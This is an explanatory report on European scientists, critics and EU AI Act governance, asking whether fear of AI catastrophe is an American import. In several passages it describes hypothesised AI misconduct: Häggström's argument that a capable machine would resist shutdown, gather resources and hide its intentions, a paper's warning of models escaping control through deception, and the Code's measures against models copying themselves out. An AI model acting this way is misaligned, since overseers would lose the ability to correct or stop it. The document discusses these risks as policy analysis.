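# European scientists in EU AI governance and the risk of AI catastrophe

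## The claim that fear of AI catastrophe is an American import

Some scientists, heads of AI companies and politicians believe advanced artificial intelligence could one day kill everyone, a possibility usually called extinction risk. Catastrophic risk is broader and covers any very large harm from AI, such as mass casualties or extinction. Many of the warnings are about loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it.

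In the European Union these ideas bear on how officials apply the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which came into force in 2024. Part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, which can do many different tasks. Companies that make the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to those models. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. The office cannot examine every risk at once, so somebody has to decide which ones come first.

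Some European critics think that fear of extinction from AI has too much influence on that decision, and that the fear came from the United States rather than being a view Europeans hold independently. Hardly anyone states the second claim so directly in print. More often, critics object to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and calculation to do the most good, or to longtermism, the related view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today.

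### What the critics argue

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, has made the fullest case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) do not deny long-term risk, but they object to the arithmetic used to weigh it against present harms. If extinction is given a probability of 1% and everyone who would otherwise have lived is counted, the expected loss exceeds any harm to people alive now, so discrimination by an algorithm can never be the top priority. They add that the probability comes from asking experts about something unprecedented, and that nobody can check it against observed frequencies.

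Loi and colleagues argue that this way of thinking has prospered because it draws outsized resources, and that it draws them because it fits the ambitions of Silicon Valley and the politics of its allies, "especially from the current US administration". The claim about the administration now looks wrong. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September 2026 the Pentagon was posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The claim about resources has better support. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco funder with roots in effective altruism, has directed to AI safety research. They also describe a fellowship through which the same funder placed an adviser with a US senator who later helped to lead the Senate's work on AI. Both examples are American, though.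 In a note to the web version of the paper, they ask European readers to picture the equivalent in the European Parliament, but they do not name a case.

CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had attacked longtermism earlier, in *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024). Policymakers normally give a future harm less weight than a present one, partly because it may never happen. CEPS argues that longtermists set this discount rate at zero, so a single worst case crowds out everything else, including pandemics and climate change, which AI might help to prevent. The argument works well against worries about the very distant future but less well against someone who expects the danger within twenty years, because at a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm twenty years away keeps about 55% of its weight. CEPS never calls the fear American, and it says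 the alarm was not unique to Silicon Valley. In September 2026 CEPS published *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks*, which opens by describing a divisive debate over catastrophic risk and growing fears of losing control.

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the sharpest accusation about motive in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, arguing that AI executives talk about future harm so that legislators forget present harm. He compares them with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who asked for more research into present harm. His best evidence is that a 2021 European Commission document on the risks of AI did not mention the collapse of society, but two years later, with the AI Act under negotiation and company heads warning of disaster, the Commission's president was talking about extinction. He admits that he is guessing about intent, and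 writes that a secret meeting of executives is possible but that they more likely noticed that the story worked.

### Von der Leyen's speech of September 2023

He is referring to Ursula von der Leyen's *2023 State of the Union Address*, which she gave to the European Parliament on 13 September. She told members that "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" had issued a warning. She then read out the full 2023 statement, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

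Kayser-Bril mistakenly attributes that sentence to an open letter "published in May 2023 by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the statement on 30 May 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, but so did several hundred other people, many of them academics, which makes it broader than corporate lobbying by two chief executives. The statement is still American in origin, since the Center, like both companies, is based in California.

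He also writes that von der Leyen praised the voluntary rules of American companies a few seconds later. In the Commission's text, she first asked Parliament to adopt the AI Act "as soon as possible" and proposed a global scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate. She then mentioned the American commitments as an example of dialogue with companies, and added that European firms should follow the Act's principles voluntarily until it took effect. The statement had plainly reached the top of the Commission within four months, but it is much harder to argue that it displaced the law, and a quotation in a speech is weak evidence of what von der Leyen believes.

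The US and the EU have since moved apart. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), summarising Politico, reports that Donald Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax", while the EU has backed a plan led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. On 1 December 2026 EU ministers called for a global safety pact, though a critic could fairly point out that they did so after a new warning from Anthropic (BriefTea, *EU ministers demand global AI safety pact after Anthropic warning*).

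### The lobby group and the officials

Two pieces of journalism describe how the fear might spread from America to Europe. In late 2022 Politico reported on the Brussels office of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extinction risk; the news site NEWS.am published a summary. The office opened in mid-2021 with a staff of three. The institute's donors included Elon Musk, and Politico noted its ties to effective altruism and some people's worry that it would distract from more pressing problems. Politico reported that the group had influenced some of the most disputed parts of the draft AI Act. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the European Parliament, found its staff sometimes too worried about technology but pragmatic and competent. They also lobbied on issues other than extinction, such as a wider ban on AI that manipulates people.

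The other piece, *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (Bertuzzi, 2026), is a comment for the regulatory news service MLex. It reports that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism and that the movement's agenda holds "increasing sway" there. The unit has about 40 people, according to a New York Times figure that Uuk cites, so a small number of like-minded recruits could matter. MLex's public summary gives neither names nor a count, and "links" can mean anything from a past grant to active membership. Given the movement's history, a link to effective altruism also doesn't imply a link to America.

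### Four claims in one

People who talk of an American import may mean any of four things, and different evidence would count against each.

- Only Americans hold the concern. Europeans who state it in public, in their own words or over their own signatures, count directly against this.
- The idea began in America. Early European writing on the subject would count against this, and so would European institutes that took it up without waiting for American ones.
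- American money spreads it. Concern that is older than the grants would count against this, as would concern among people who never received any.
- It serves American companies. Here the thing to watch is the companies' conduct. If they fight the rules that worried people ask for, the concern is costing them something.

Lists of European names are direct evidence only on the claim that Americans alone hold the concern. Even a thousand European signatures would not show who first had the idea, who paid for the conferences where the signatories met, or who profits. A Dutch or Italian scientist can sincerely hold a view first encountered at an event with an American sponsor. None of the four claims, true or false, would settle whether the danger is real.

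### Where the idea began

The British mathematician Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 I. J. Good, another British mathematician, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, put the argument in the form that has lasted. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. Such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

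Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, did most to turn remarks like these into an academic subject. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he argued that a system far more capable than humans could pursue goals fatal to humanity unless its makers had first worked out how to control it. The British astronomer Martin Rees, the Australian philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Effective altruism also comes from Oxford. Nolan and Forlini trace it to 2009, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started a pledge to give a tenth of one's income to effective charities.

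Americans also raised the concern early. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines whose purposes their makers could not correct in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher in California, wrote about the dangers of AI through the 2000s. Bostrom drew on his work, and Tallinn has credited Yudkowsky with prompting his interest. Ideas travelled in both directions for decades, so the claim that the idea began in America fails. A critic in Paris or Warsaw might answer that Oxford and Cambridge are not the whole of Europe and that "Anglo-American import" would be more accurate, which is fair on the history alone.

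### American money

The claim about money is better supported. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended £1.6 million for Bostrom's institute. *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* records a much larger award in 2018, worth up to £13.4 million over three years, of which the funder had committed about $12.3 million by the last update. In 2022 it gave $509,543 to a summer research programme for students in Cambridge, which is separate from the Cambridge centre. According to the grant note, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative — Summer Research Program*, the money was for outreach to enlarge the community of people who want to improve the long-term future. American money was therefore used to spread the concern in Europe, but it did not create the concern there, since the Oxford institute was twelve years old when the 2017 grant arrived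 and *Superintelligence* had been out for three years.

The Future of Life Institute spends less in Brussels than its reputation suggests. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* reports that the institute declared €446,619 for EU advocacy for 2024, including salaries and a consultancy. That is about 3% of its total spending that year, which its own *Finances* page puts at $17 million. The 162 companies with EU lobbying budgets above €1 million spent a combined total of at least €343 million in 2024, Proto Thema reported, citing research by two campaign groups. Their average is nearly five times the institute's figure.

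The institute has its address in California, and Musk paid for its first grants, but a later version of its finances page names Vitalik Buterin, a Russian-born Canadian programmer, as its largest donor "by far". The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the institute's entry in the German lobby register, lists the Lightcone Foundation as the source of nearly all of its €38.5 million in gifts for 2025, but does not record who is behind the foundation.

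American foundations also fund European groups that work on rights and accountability in AI, so if American grants discredit a European's worry about extinction, they also discredit some European worries about discrimination. The European AI & Society Fund, which supports such groups, acknowledges in *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) that American foundations have funded civil-society work on AI for longer and more generously than European ones. It found that the groups it supports relied heavily on three donors, one of which was the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's American philanthropy.

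The evidence is mixed on whether the concern serves American companies. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruism has grown too close to the companies it worries about, and the Future of Life Institute has described working closely with leading AI developers on its policy positions on its AI Act website. But the institute takes no donations from AI companies and, according to Politico, its arguments prevailed over those of Google and Microsoft. Big Tech lobbied hard to keep advanced AI outside the Act, according to an article in Social Europe. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) describes how the European start-ups Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha helped by pressing the French and German governments in the same direction.

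### Three meanings of "European"

Whether someone counts as European can depend on their nationality, where they work, or a public role, such as a post in an EU institution or an appointment by a European government. These criteria often give different answers. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, counts by nationality, although his employer is Californian. He is a Dutch former diplomat, and SCAI's *Mark Brakel* (2025) lists him under the Netherlands. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the 2023 statement, is British but made his career largely in Toronto, so he counts by nationality but does not count by place of work. Yoshua Bengio works in Montreal but counts by public role, because he helped to chair the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

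Nationality is the best guide to whether people from Europe fear an AI catastrophe. Place of work is a better guide to European universities and laboratories, including their foreign staff. A public role shows whom European authorities trust with a task, but not necessarily what that person believes. Britain complicates all three measures because it left the EU in 2020. Bostrom's institute in Oxford was inside the EU when it opened in 2005 and outside it when it closed in 2024.

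## European signatories of the 2023 extinction-risk statement

The 2023 statement reads in full, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center confirmed signatories by email or personal contact. More people could sign later through a form on its website.

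The Center lists nearly every signatory under either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", but it uses these labels loosely. The first group includes many company researchers, as well as the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The second includes politicians, philosophers and the musician Grimes, but also Joseph Sifakis of Grenoble, who won the 2007 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

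### Counting the scientists by country

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as archived on 4 October 2024, shows about 690 names above a "Show More" button, so any count from it is a minimum. A little over 300 are AI scientists. The table groups them by the country of their institution. People who list two institutions are counted under the first, so Vincent Conitzer, of Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, is counted in the United States. Google DeepMind has its own row because it is based in London but has an American parent company and staff in both countries.

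| First-listed institution | AI scientists |
|---|---|
| European Union | 36 |
| United Kingdom, without Google DeepMind | 24 |
| Google DeepMind, country not given | 59 |
| United States | about 130 |
| Rest of the world | about 57 |

The 36 in the EU work in 15 countries. Germany has nine, and Belgium, France, Portugal, Spain and Sweden have three each. All hold academic posts except Gregor Joeris, chief technology officer of the German software company SERgroup. About 50 of the "Other Notable Figures" also work in the EU, many of them professors of subjects such as physics, philosophy and psychology.

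These numbers show that Americans are not alone in the concern. They also partly support the critics, because American AI scientists on the list outnumber those in the EU by more than three to one. More than half of the Americans work for companies or non-profits, especially OpenAI and Anthropic, and among academics the ratio falls to about 60 to 35. Even that looks low for the EU. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers around the world in 2024, and more of its respondents lived in the EU (29%) than worked in the United States (25%). EU scientists may have been less worried, or fewer of them may have heard about a statement organised from San Francisco, but the list doesn't show which.

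Counting by workplace also leaves out Europeans who work outside the EU. The Next Web's *AI poses 'risk of extinction,' warn European tech luminaries* (2023) named Geoffrey Hinton, London-born Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, and former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid as examples of European signatories. Only Kaljulaid would appear in a count of people based in the EU. The Center did not record signatories' nationalities, so nobody can count the whole list that way.

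### Who the EU signatories are

Several of the 36 are prominent in European AI research. Frank Hutter is professor of machine learning at Freiburg and heads the local unit of ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning laboratories. Holger Hoos, of Aachen and Leiden, co-founded CLAIRE, an association that campaigns for European AI research. Hoos, his Aachen colleague Hector Geffner and André Platzer in Karlsruhe all hold Alexander von Humboldt professorships, which the German government pays for. Christoph Lampert works on machine learning and computer vision at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. Michal Pechoucek is a professor at the Czech Technical University in Prague and chief technology officer at Gen Digital, a cybersecurity company. Yves Moreau, of Leuven, is best known for campaigning against the use of DNA databases to police Uyghurs in China.

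Among public officials, Kaljulaid is the best known. Roberto Baldoni had been director general of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency.

Few of the European signatories have had a role in EU AI policy. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia who studies how to measure the abilities of AI systems, co-wrote a 2020 report on the maturity of AI technologies for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Nicolas Moës worked on the AI Act from outside the EU institutions. He signed as director of European AI governance at The Future Society, a non-profit active in Brussels and the United States. Yoshua Bengio also signed, though he counts as European only through his work on the Code.

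### What a signature shows

Signing took a few minutes and carried no commitments. The statement gives no probability, date or policy, so both a person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and a person who expects it within ten years could sign. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed and continued building more powerful systems. The signatories were also self-selected, and some probably recruited colleagues. Three of Germany's nine signatories are at Aachen, and three of the "Other Notable Figures" are at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg.

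The statement's American publisher matters more for how people came to be asked to sign than for what they believe. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, signed it, as did five Open Philanthropy staff. A critic could reasonably say that an American network organised the statement, but most of the EU signatories had secure academic posts at European institutions and no obvious need to please that network.

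The Center for AI Safety did not ask signatories to rank extinction above other harms. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, published a week after the statement, listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weapons among the other risks that needed attention, and supported a proposal to make AI developers legally liable for harm.

### Signatories' own reasons

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers, argues in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that engineers should be able to build machines much more capable than the human brain, perhaps soon. Evolution produced human intelligence by a slow and clumsy search, and he thinks it would be bizarre if that search had found the best brain possible. He also argues that almost any goal can go with high intelligence, and that only a tiny share of possible goals put human welfare first. Whatever its goal, a capable machine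 would have reasons to avoid being switched off, gather resources and hide its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them. Häggström does not regard this as proven, but he thinks it would be foolish to ignore.

He has largely stopped making the longtermist argument that CEPS and AlgorithmWatch attack. He still thinks it is valid but considers it a roundabout way to make the point when people now alive "risk being murdered by AI in a matter of years".

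Some of Häggström's sources are American. He takes the argument about goals from Steve Omohundro, a Californian researcher, and from Bostrom, and he remarks that the closer people are to San Francisco, the sooner they expect powerful AI. He had been publishing on the subject for years before the statement, and his work includes a 2019 paper on Omohundro and Bostrom's theory and a 2021 book in Swedish.

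Two British signatories who work in North America give shorter versions. Hinton, whom Häggström quotes, considers the prospect of much smarter machines replacing people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", though he adds that these two harms are happening now and need urgent attention. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, argues from the mathematics of optimisation that a system told to maximise something that depends on only a few variables will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, a system powerful enough to carry out its instruction can produce a terrible result without any malice.

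### European scientists who disagree

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London (UCL), complained in *Science* in 2024 that talk of AI safety leaves less attention for ordinary harms. Häggström replies with two studies. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew during 2023, after the warnings about extinction. The other, an experiment, found that people became more willing to support action on present harms after reading about extinction risk. He concedes that neither study settles the matter, since much else happened in 2023, including the release of GPT-4. But the burden of proof now falls on those who say that one concern crowds out the other.

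Stilgoe also co-wrote the 2024 survey, in which O'Donovan and colleagues raise a different objection. They argue that a few company leaders and famous scientists dominate the debate, and that asking experts for the probability of extinction treats them as having special access to the future. Sociologists of technology have found that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than those one step removed. This is a good reason to distrust precise numbers, but not to conclude that the danger is small.

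In 2021, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, two philosophers then at Eindhoven, argued that the case for extinction risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that outdid people at everything would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. A machine that killed everyone to make more paperclips, as in Bostrom's example, would have only instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at reaching whatever goal it was given. They argued that a machine with general intelligence ought to see that the killing was wrong. Häggström answers that they confuse facts with values, because a machine might fully understand that people object and still not care. He seems right that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals. Whether real systems would acquire such harmful goals depends on how companies train them, so neither side can settle the question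 by argument.

The French computer scientist Yann LeCun, also a Turing laureate, has argued for years that the urge to dominate comes from evolution and that machines will not have it unless someone builds it in. Häggström counts him among those who see overregulation as the greater danger. In 2023 LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, and the Center's press release notes that no leader of Meta had signed. The most famous European sceptic thus worked for an American company with a strong interest in light regulation. This does not prove that he was insincere, but it makes it hard to present scepticism as the independent European view.

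Häggström also criticises Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin and Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå in Sweden, whom he debated in October 2023. He says that critics like Dignum rarely explain why they consider the risk negligible, and that their arguments fail when they do, but he is describing his opponents' views. The others he cites for dismissing the danger include two Americans, Meredith Whittaker and Melanie Mitchell.

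### What surveys of researchers show

Surveys reach people who would never sign an open letter. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and reported the answers by region. In October 2023 they wrote to researchers who had published the year before in six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered most of them $50. Of 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

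The median answer was 5% among people who had graduated in Europe, 5% among those from North America and 10% among those from Asia. The North American figure is not the highest, which is evidence against the concern being mainly American. The comparison is rough, because respondents tend to choose round numbers, so equal medians can hide real differences, and because someone who graduated in Athens may now work in California. Equal medians also don't show where people got the idea.

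Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined an invitation to take the survey because he thought many of the questions took the danger for granted. AI Impacts, the Berkeley group that ran the survey, answers in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions produced medians of 5% or, in one case, 10%. But all four asked about outcomes as bad as extinction, so this only partly answers Dietterich. Grace and colleagues also cite a study of college graduates whose estimates of the risk from AI varied nearly a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. Katja Grace also signed the 2023 statement. None of this obviously affects Europeans more than Americans, so the comparison between regions is more trustworthy than the 5% figure. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues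 published a revised version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, with Dignum as the associate editor.

In the UCL survey, by contrast, only 3.4% of written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk. Another 4% concerned keeping AI under control or in line with human values. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take part. They analysed 4,260 responses and sorted 3,718 written answers by topic. They compared the answers by gender, sector and several attitudes, but not by country.

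The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still name misinformation as the main worry, because misinformation is certain and already happening. With 51 categories, no single worry could get a large share. The UCL result is evidence against the claim that most AI researchers, European or not, put extinction first.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the UCL team, comes close to claiming that worry about existential risk is an American import. She writes that the language of existential risk has grown out of "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology" into a more mainstream way of thinking. The link to Silicon Valley is her own reading, because the survey had no question about where respondents' worries came from. She also reports that the 3% share was about the same in universities and in industry.

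### The appeals of 2025

Two later appeals made more specific demands. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do and on ways to enforce those limits. Its three organisers were the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley. The call is less American than the 2023 statement, but it is weaker evidence of concern about extinction because its text focuses on engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, human rights violations and the difficulty of keeping control, and never mentions extinction.

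The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, as archived on 13 May 2026, includes only two of the 36 EU-based scientists from the earlier list: Hernández-Orallo and Mounîm El-Yacoubi of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. Moës also signed again. Many of the European names are new, including Dino Pedreschi and Fosca Giannotti in Pisa and Katharina Morik, who held the chair of AI at Dortmund. The call reached further into European politics than the 2023 statement had. At least six members of the European Parliament signed, from the Greens to the French centre-right, as did three people who had chaired or vice-chaired work on the Code.

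The Future of Life Institute published the other appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Extinction is one of the reasons it gives. Hinton, Russell and Bengio signed, as did Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Paolo Benanti, an Italian friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed in 2023, did not. The 2023 statement had not required them to do anything, but a ban would have stopped work their companies were doing.

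## The chairs of the EU Code of Practice and what they wrote

Drafting the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took about nine months. The drafters had to decide which dangers the makers of the most advanced models should look for, how to measure them and when to hold a model back. The Code is voluntary, but companies that follow it have a simpler way to show the AI Office that they comply with the AI Act.

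### How the AI Office chose the chairs

Many auditors had the impression that companies were promising the minimum in the EU's first code of practice on disinformation, in 2018. According to an opinion piece in Euronews (2024), the Commission later pressed the participants to accept an independent academic as chair, and the AI Office copied that arrangement. The piece called the future chairs of the AI code "de facto pen holders".

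The European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest* (2024) invited academics and other independent experts to apply as chairs by 25 August 2024. Applicants needed relevant expertise, experience of running large consultations and no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. The work was unpaid. The chairs would write the drafts but could not adopt them. The AI Office proposed the initial list of risks and would judge the finished text together with the AI Board, which represents the member states. If the text fell short, the Commission could impose its own rules.

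Three members of the European Parliament, Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, asked the Commission how it was choosing the chairs and how they could deliver a good code in so little time. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the appointments. Kroet reported in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* that the Commission had still not answered when it announced the chairs on 30 September.

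The Commission says in its notice, republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), that it also aimed for a balance of countries and of men and women. The table gives nationalities and workplaces as listed in the notice.

| Working group | Name and role | Nationality | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, co-chair | Spain | ELLIS Alicante |
| | Alexander Peukert, co-chair | Germany | Goethe University Frankfurt |
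| | Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair | United States | Stanford |
| | Céline Castets-Renard, vice-chair | France | University of Ottawa |
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, chair | Austria | Medical University of Vienna |
| | Marta Ziosi, vice-chair | Italy | Oxford |
| | Alexander Zacherl, vice-chair | Germany | Independent |
| Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, chair | Canada | Université de Montréal |
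| | Daniel Privitera, vice-chair | Italy and Germany | KIRA Center, Berlin |
| | Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chair | Canada | Cambridge |
| Governance of AI companies | Marietje Schaake, chair | Netherlands | Stanford |
| | Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | Sweden | Center for a New American Security (adjunct) |
| | Anka Reuel, vice-chair | Germany | Stanford |

Ten of the 13 are EU nationals, but only four of those ten worked in the EU. Three of the 13 came from Stanford, more than from any European institution. Britain's influence is just as visible in the three groups that dealt with systemic risk. Rajkumar co-founded the British government's AI Safety Institute, Zacherl helped build its research team, and Anderljung had been seconded to the Cabinet Office.

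Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, and about 430 submissions had already come in. The chairs published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025, collecting comments after each one. They also held separate workshops with companies that make general-purpose models. The European Commission later counted more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The final Code, due in April 2025, came out on 10 July.

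### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio was born in Paris and has spent his career in Montreal, where he founded the research institute Mila. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. He has written that he paid little attention to the danger of extinction until the winter of 2022–23, when ChatGPT led him to shorten his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or longer to between five and twenty years.

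He gave his reasons in a May 2023 essay, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. Brains are biological machines, so he sees no barrier in principle to building a machine as intelligent as a person. Such a machine would have an immediate advantage over people, because computers can copy themselves and share what they learn far faster. Somebody might give it a destructive goal on purpose, or it might acquire one by accident because nobody knows how to specify exactly what people want.

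In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his co-authors argued that the danger comes from combining high intelligence with goals and the ability to act. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities but pursue no goals of its own. It could estimate the chance that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI.

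He told the Wall Street Journal that October that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. His argument resembles the reasoning AlgorithmWatch attacks, in which a small probability outweighs everything else, but it doesn't depend on counting people not yet born. In January 2026 he told Fortune that LawZero's work had made him much more optimistic about a technical solution.

Bengio therefore endorses the concern about extinction without reservation. Critics can point out that LawZero's first donors included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, but he changed his mind about the risk more than two years before LawZero existed. Because he is Canadian, his views are weak evidence of what European scientists think.

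### The other chairs

Bengio is the only one of the 13 whose name is visible in the October 2024 copy of the 2023 statement. That copy is incomplete, and not signing shows little about what a person thinks, so the others' own writing is a better guide.

Anderljung's views come closest to Bengio's. He was the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), and his co-authors included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper warns that the most capable models could help people make biological weapons or could escape human control through deception, and it proposes safety standards, mandatory reporting and possibly licences. It describes severe risks to public safety but does not estimate the chance of extinction, so it agrees with Bengio about catastrophic risk and loss of control, but not necessarily about extinction.

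Privitera's position is similar. He and Bengio argued in *Time* in November 2023 that governments did not have to choose between AI progress, safety and democratic control, and should invest in all three. He takes catastrophic risk seriously and has made it a large part of his work, including as lead writer of the International AI Safety Report. Neither that job nor the article commits him to a view on how likely extinction is.

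Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, is the clearest critic of the industry among them. In her book *The Tech Coup: How to Save Democracy from Silicon Valley* (2024), she argues that technology companies have taken over functions that belong to governments. In the Financial Times in June 2023, days after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, she argued that chief executives should be kept away from writing AI regulation. Her objection to corporate power is compatible with thinking that AI could be catastrophic. It is hard to see her as a proponent of Silicon Valley ideology, despite her post at Stanford.

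Reuel's work is mostly about the tools that regulators lack. In April 2023 she co-wrote an article in *The Economist* calling for an international agency for AI. She also led *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), which covers questions such as how an outsider could verify a company's claims about a model. Regulators would need those tools whether the danger was discrimination or extinction, and she does not rank the two in that paper.

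Oliver and Samwald say little about extinction in their best-known work. Oliver's framework for responsible AI, FATEN, covers principles such as fairness, autonomy, transparency and avoiding harm. Samwald's research group studied how quickly AI systems reach the top scores on standard tests. His biography in the Commission's notice says that he wants AI systems to be "safe and reliable", a goal almost any researcher would share.

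### What the law already required

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through a model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread at scale. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under Article 56, the AI Office must arrange codes of practice that take account of "international approaches".

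Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists the risks those approaches had identified. They include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and problems of control when a model's behaviour departs from human intent. Discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy are also on the list. Recitals are not binding, but they guide how people interpret a law. The Parliament and the member states had agreed on Recital 110 before the AI Office appointed any chair, so the chairs did not introduce loss of control into EU law.

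The chairs did decide how much weight to give each item. In the Code's Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies must always examine four risks:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing such accidents
- loss of control, which means people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"
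- helping people to carry out large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

Extinction is not on the list, although any of the first three risks could in theory contribute to it. Three of the four come almost directly from the recital, while the other, harmful manipulation, is broader than the disinformation mentioned there. The recital and the chairs' first draft also included discrimination, but the final list does not.

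### What the Code requires companies to do

A company that signs the chapter first writes a safety framework. Then, before releasing a model, it identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable, reduces any that are not, and then assesses them again. The analysis includes testing the model, working out how harm could happen, and estimating how likely and severe it would be.

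To decide how much risk is acceptable, the company defines tiers of dangerous capability for each of the four risks. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can do, and the company must say in advance which protections each tier would require. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something. If the risk is too high, the company must not proceed. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well, and the company must send the AI Office a report before release.

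The chapter also treats models as a possible threat to the company that built them. Its security measures include isolating models so that they cannot copy themselves to outside systems, and its definition of an insider threat covers AI systems as well as disgruntled employees.

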